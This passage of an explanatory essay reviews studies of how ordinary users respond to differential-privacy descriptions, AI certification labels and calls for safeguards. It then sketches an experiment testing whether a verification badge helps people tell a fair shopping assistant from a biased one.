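Researchers have studied ordinary users' reactions more directly in the case of differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee for statistics about people. An organisation adds random noise to its results so that nobody can learn much about any one person from them. Including a person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^*ε*, where the organisation chooses *ε*. With *ε* = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so one person's data makes almost no difference. With *ε* = 5, it is about 148. An organisation can truthfully call either system differentially private, although the first may protect people far better than the second.

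In 2021, Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles published *"I need a better description"*, a set of surveys with 2,424 respondents. People cared about the leaks that differential privacy prevents, and were more willing to share information when such leaks were less likely. But the descriptions that organisations used gave people haphazard expectations, some of them wrong. For instance, the company still holds everyone's original data in some systems but never receives it in others, and a user who hears only that mathematics protects her privacy can easily be mistaken about which kind she is using. The description may make her more willing to share data without helping her judge when to do so.

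In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels showing that an auditor had approved an AI system. The labels increased people's trust and their willingness to use AI, especially where the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels could ease worries about privacy more readily than worries about how well a system performs. This is good evidence that labels persuade people, but whether they improve people's judgement depends on whether bad systems can get them too.

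Many people want assurance about AI systems. A 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that only 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems. About four in five said they would be more willing if there were safeguards such as human oversight, reliability monitoring and independent checks. Respondents were predicting their own behavior, and the safeguards address companies' conduct as well as technical failure.

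No participants in these three studies were told that an AI system had been formally verified, so the studies don't show how users would react to that claim. An experiment could give some people a fair shopping assistant and others a biased one, and show half of each group a badge with a short account of what had been proved. Suppose that, without the badge, half the people in each group follow the assistant's advice. If the badge raises this to 70 percent for both assistants, it has increased trust without helping people distinguish the fair assistant from the biased one. But suppose the badge raises the figure to 70 percent for the fair assistant and lowers it to 30 percent for the biased one, because people notice from the account that the proof doesn't cover payments. Their trust is then better placed, even though the average is still 50 percent.
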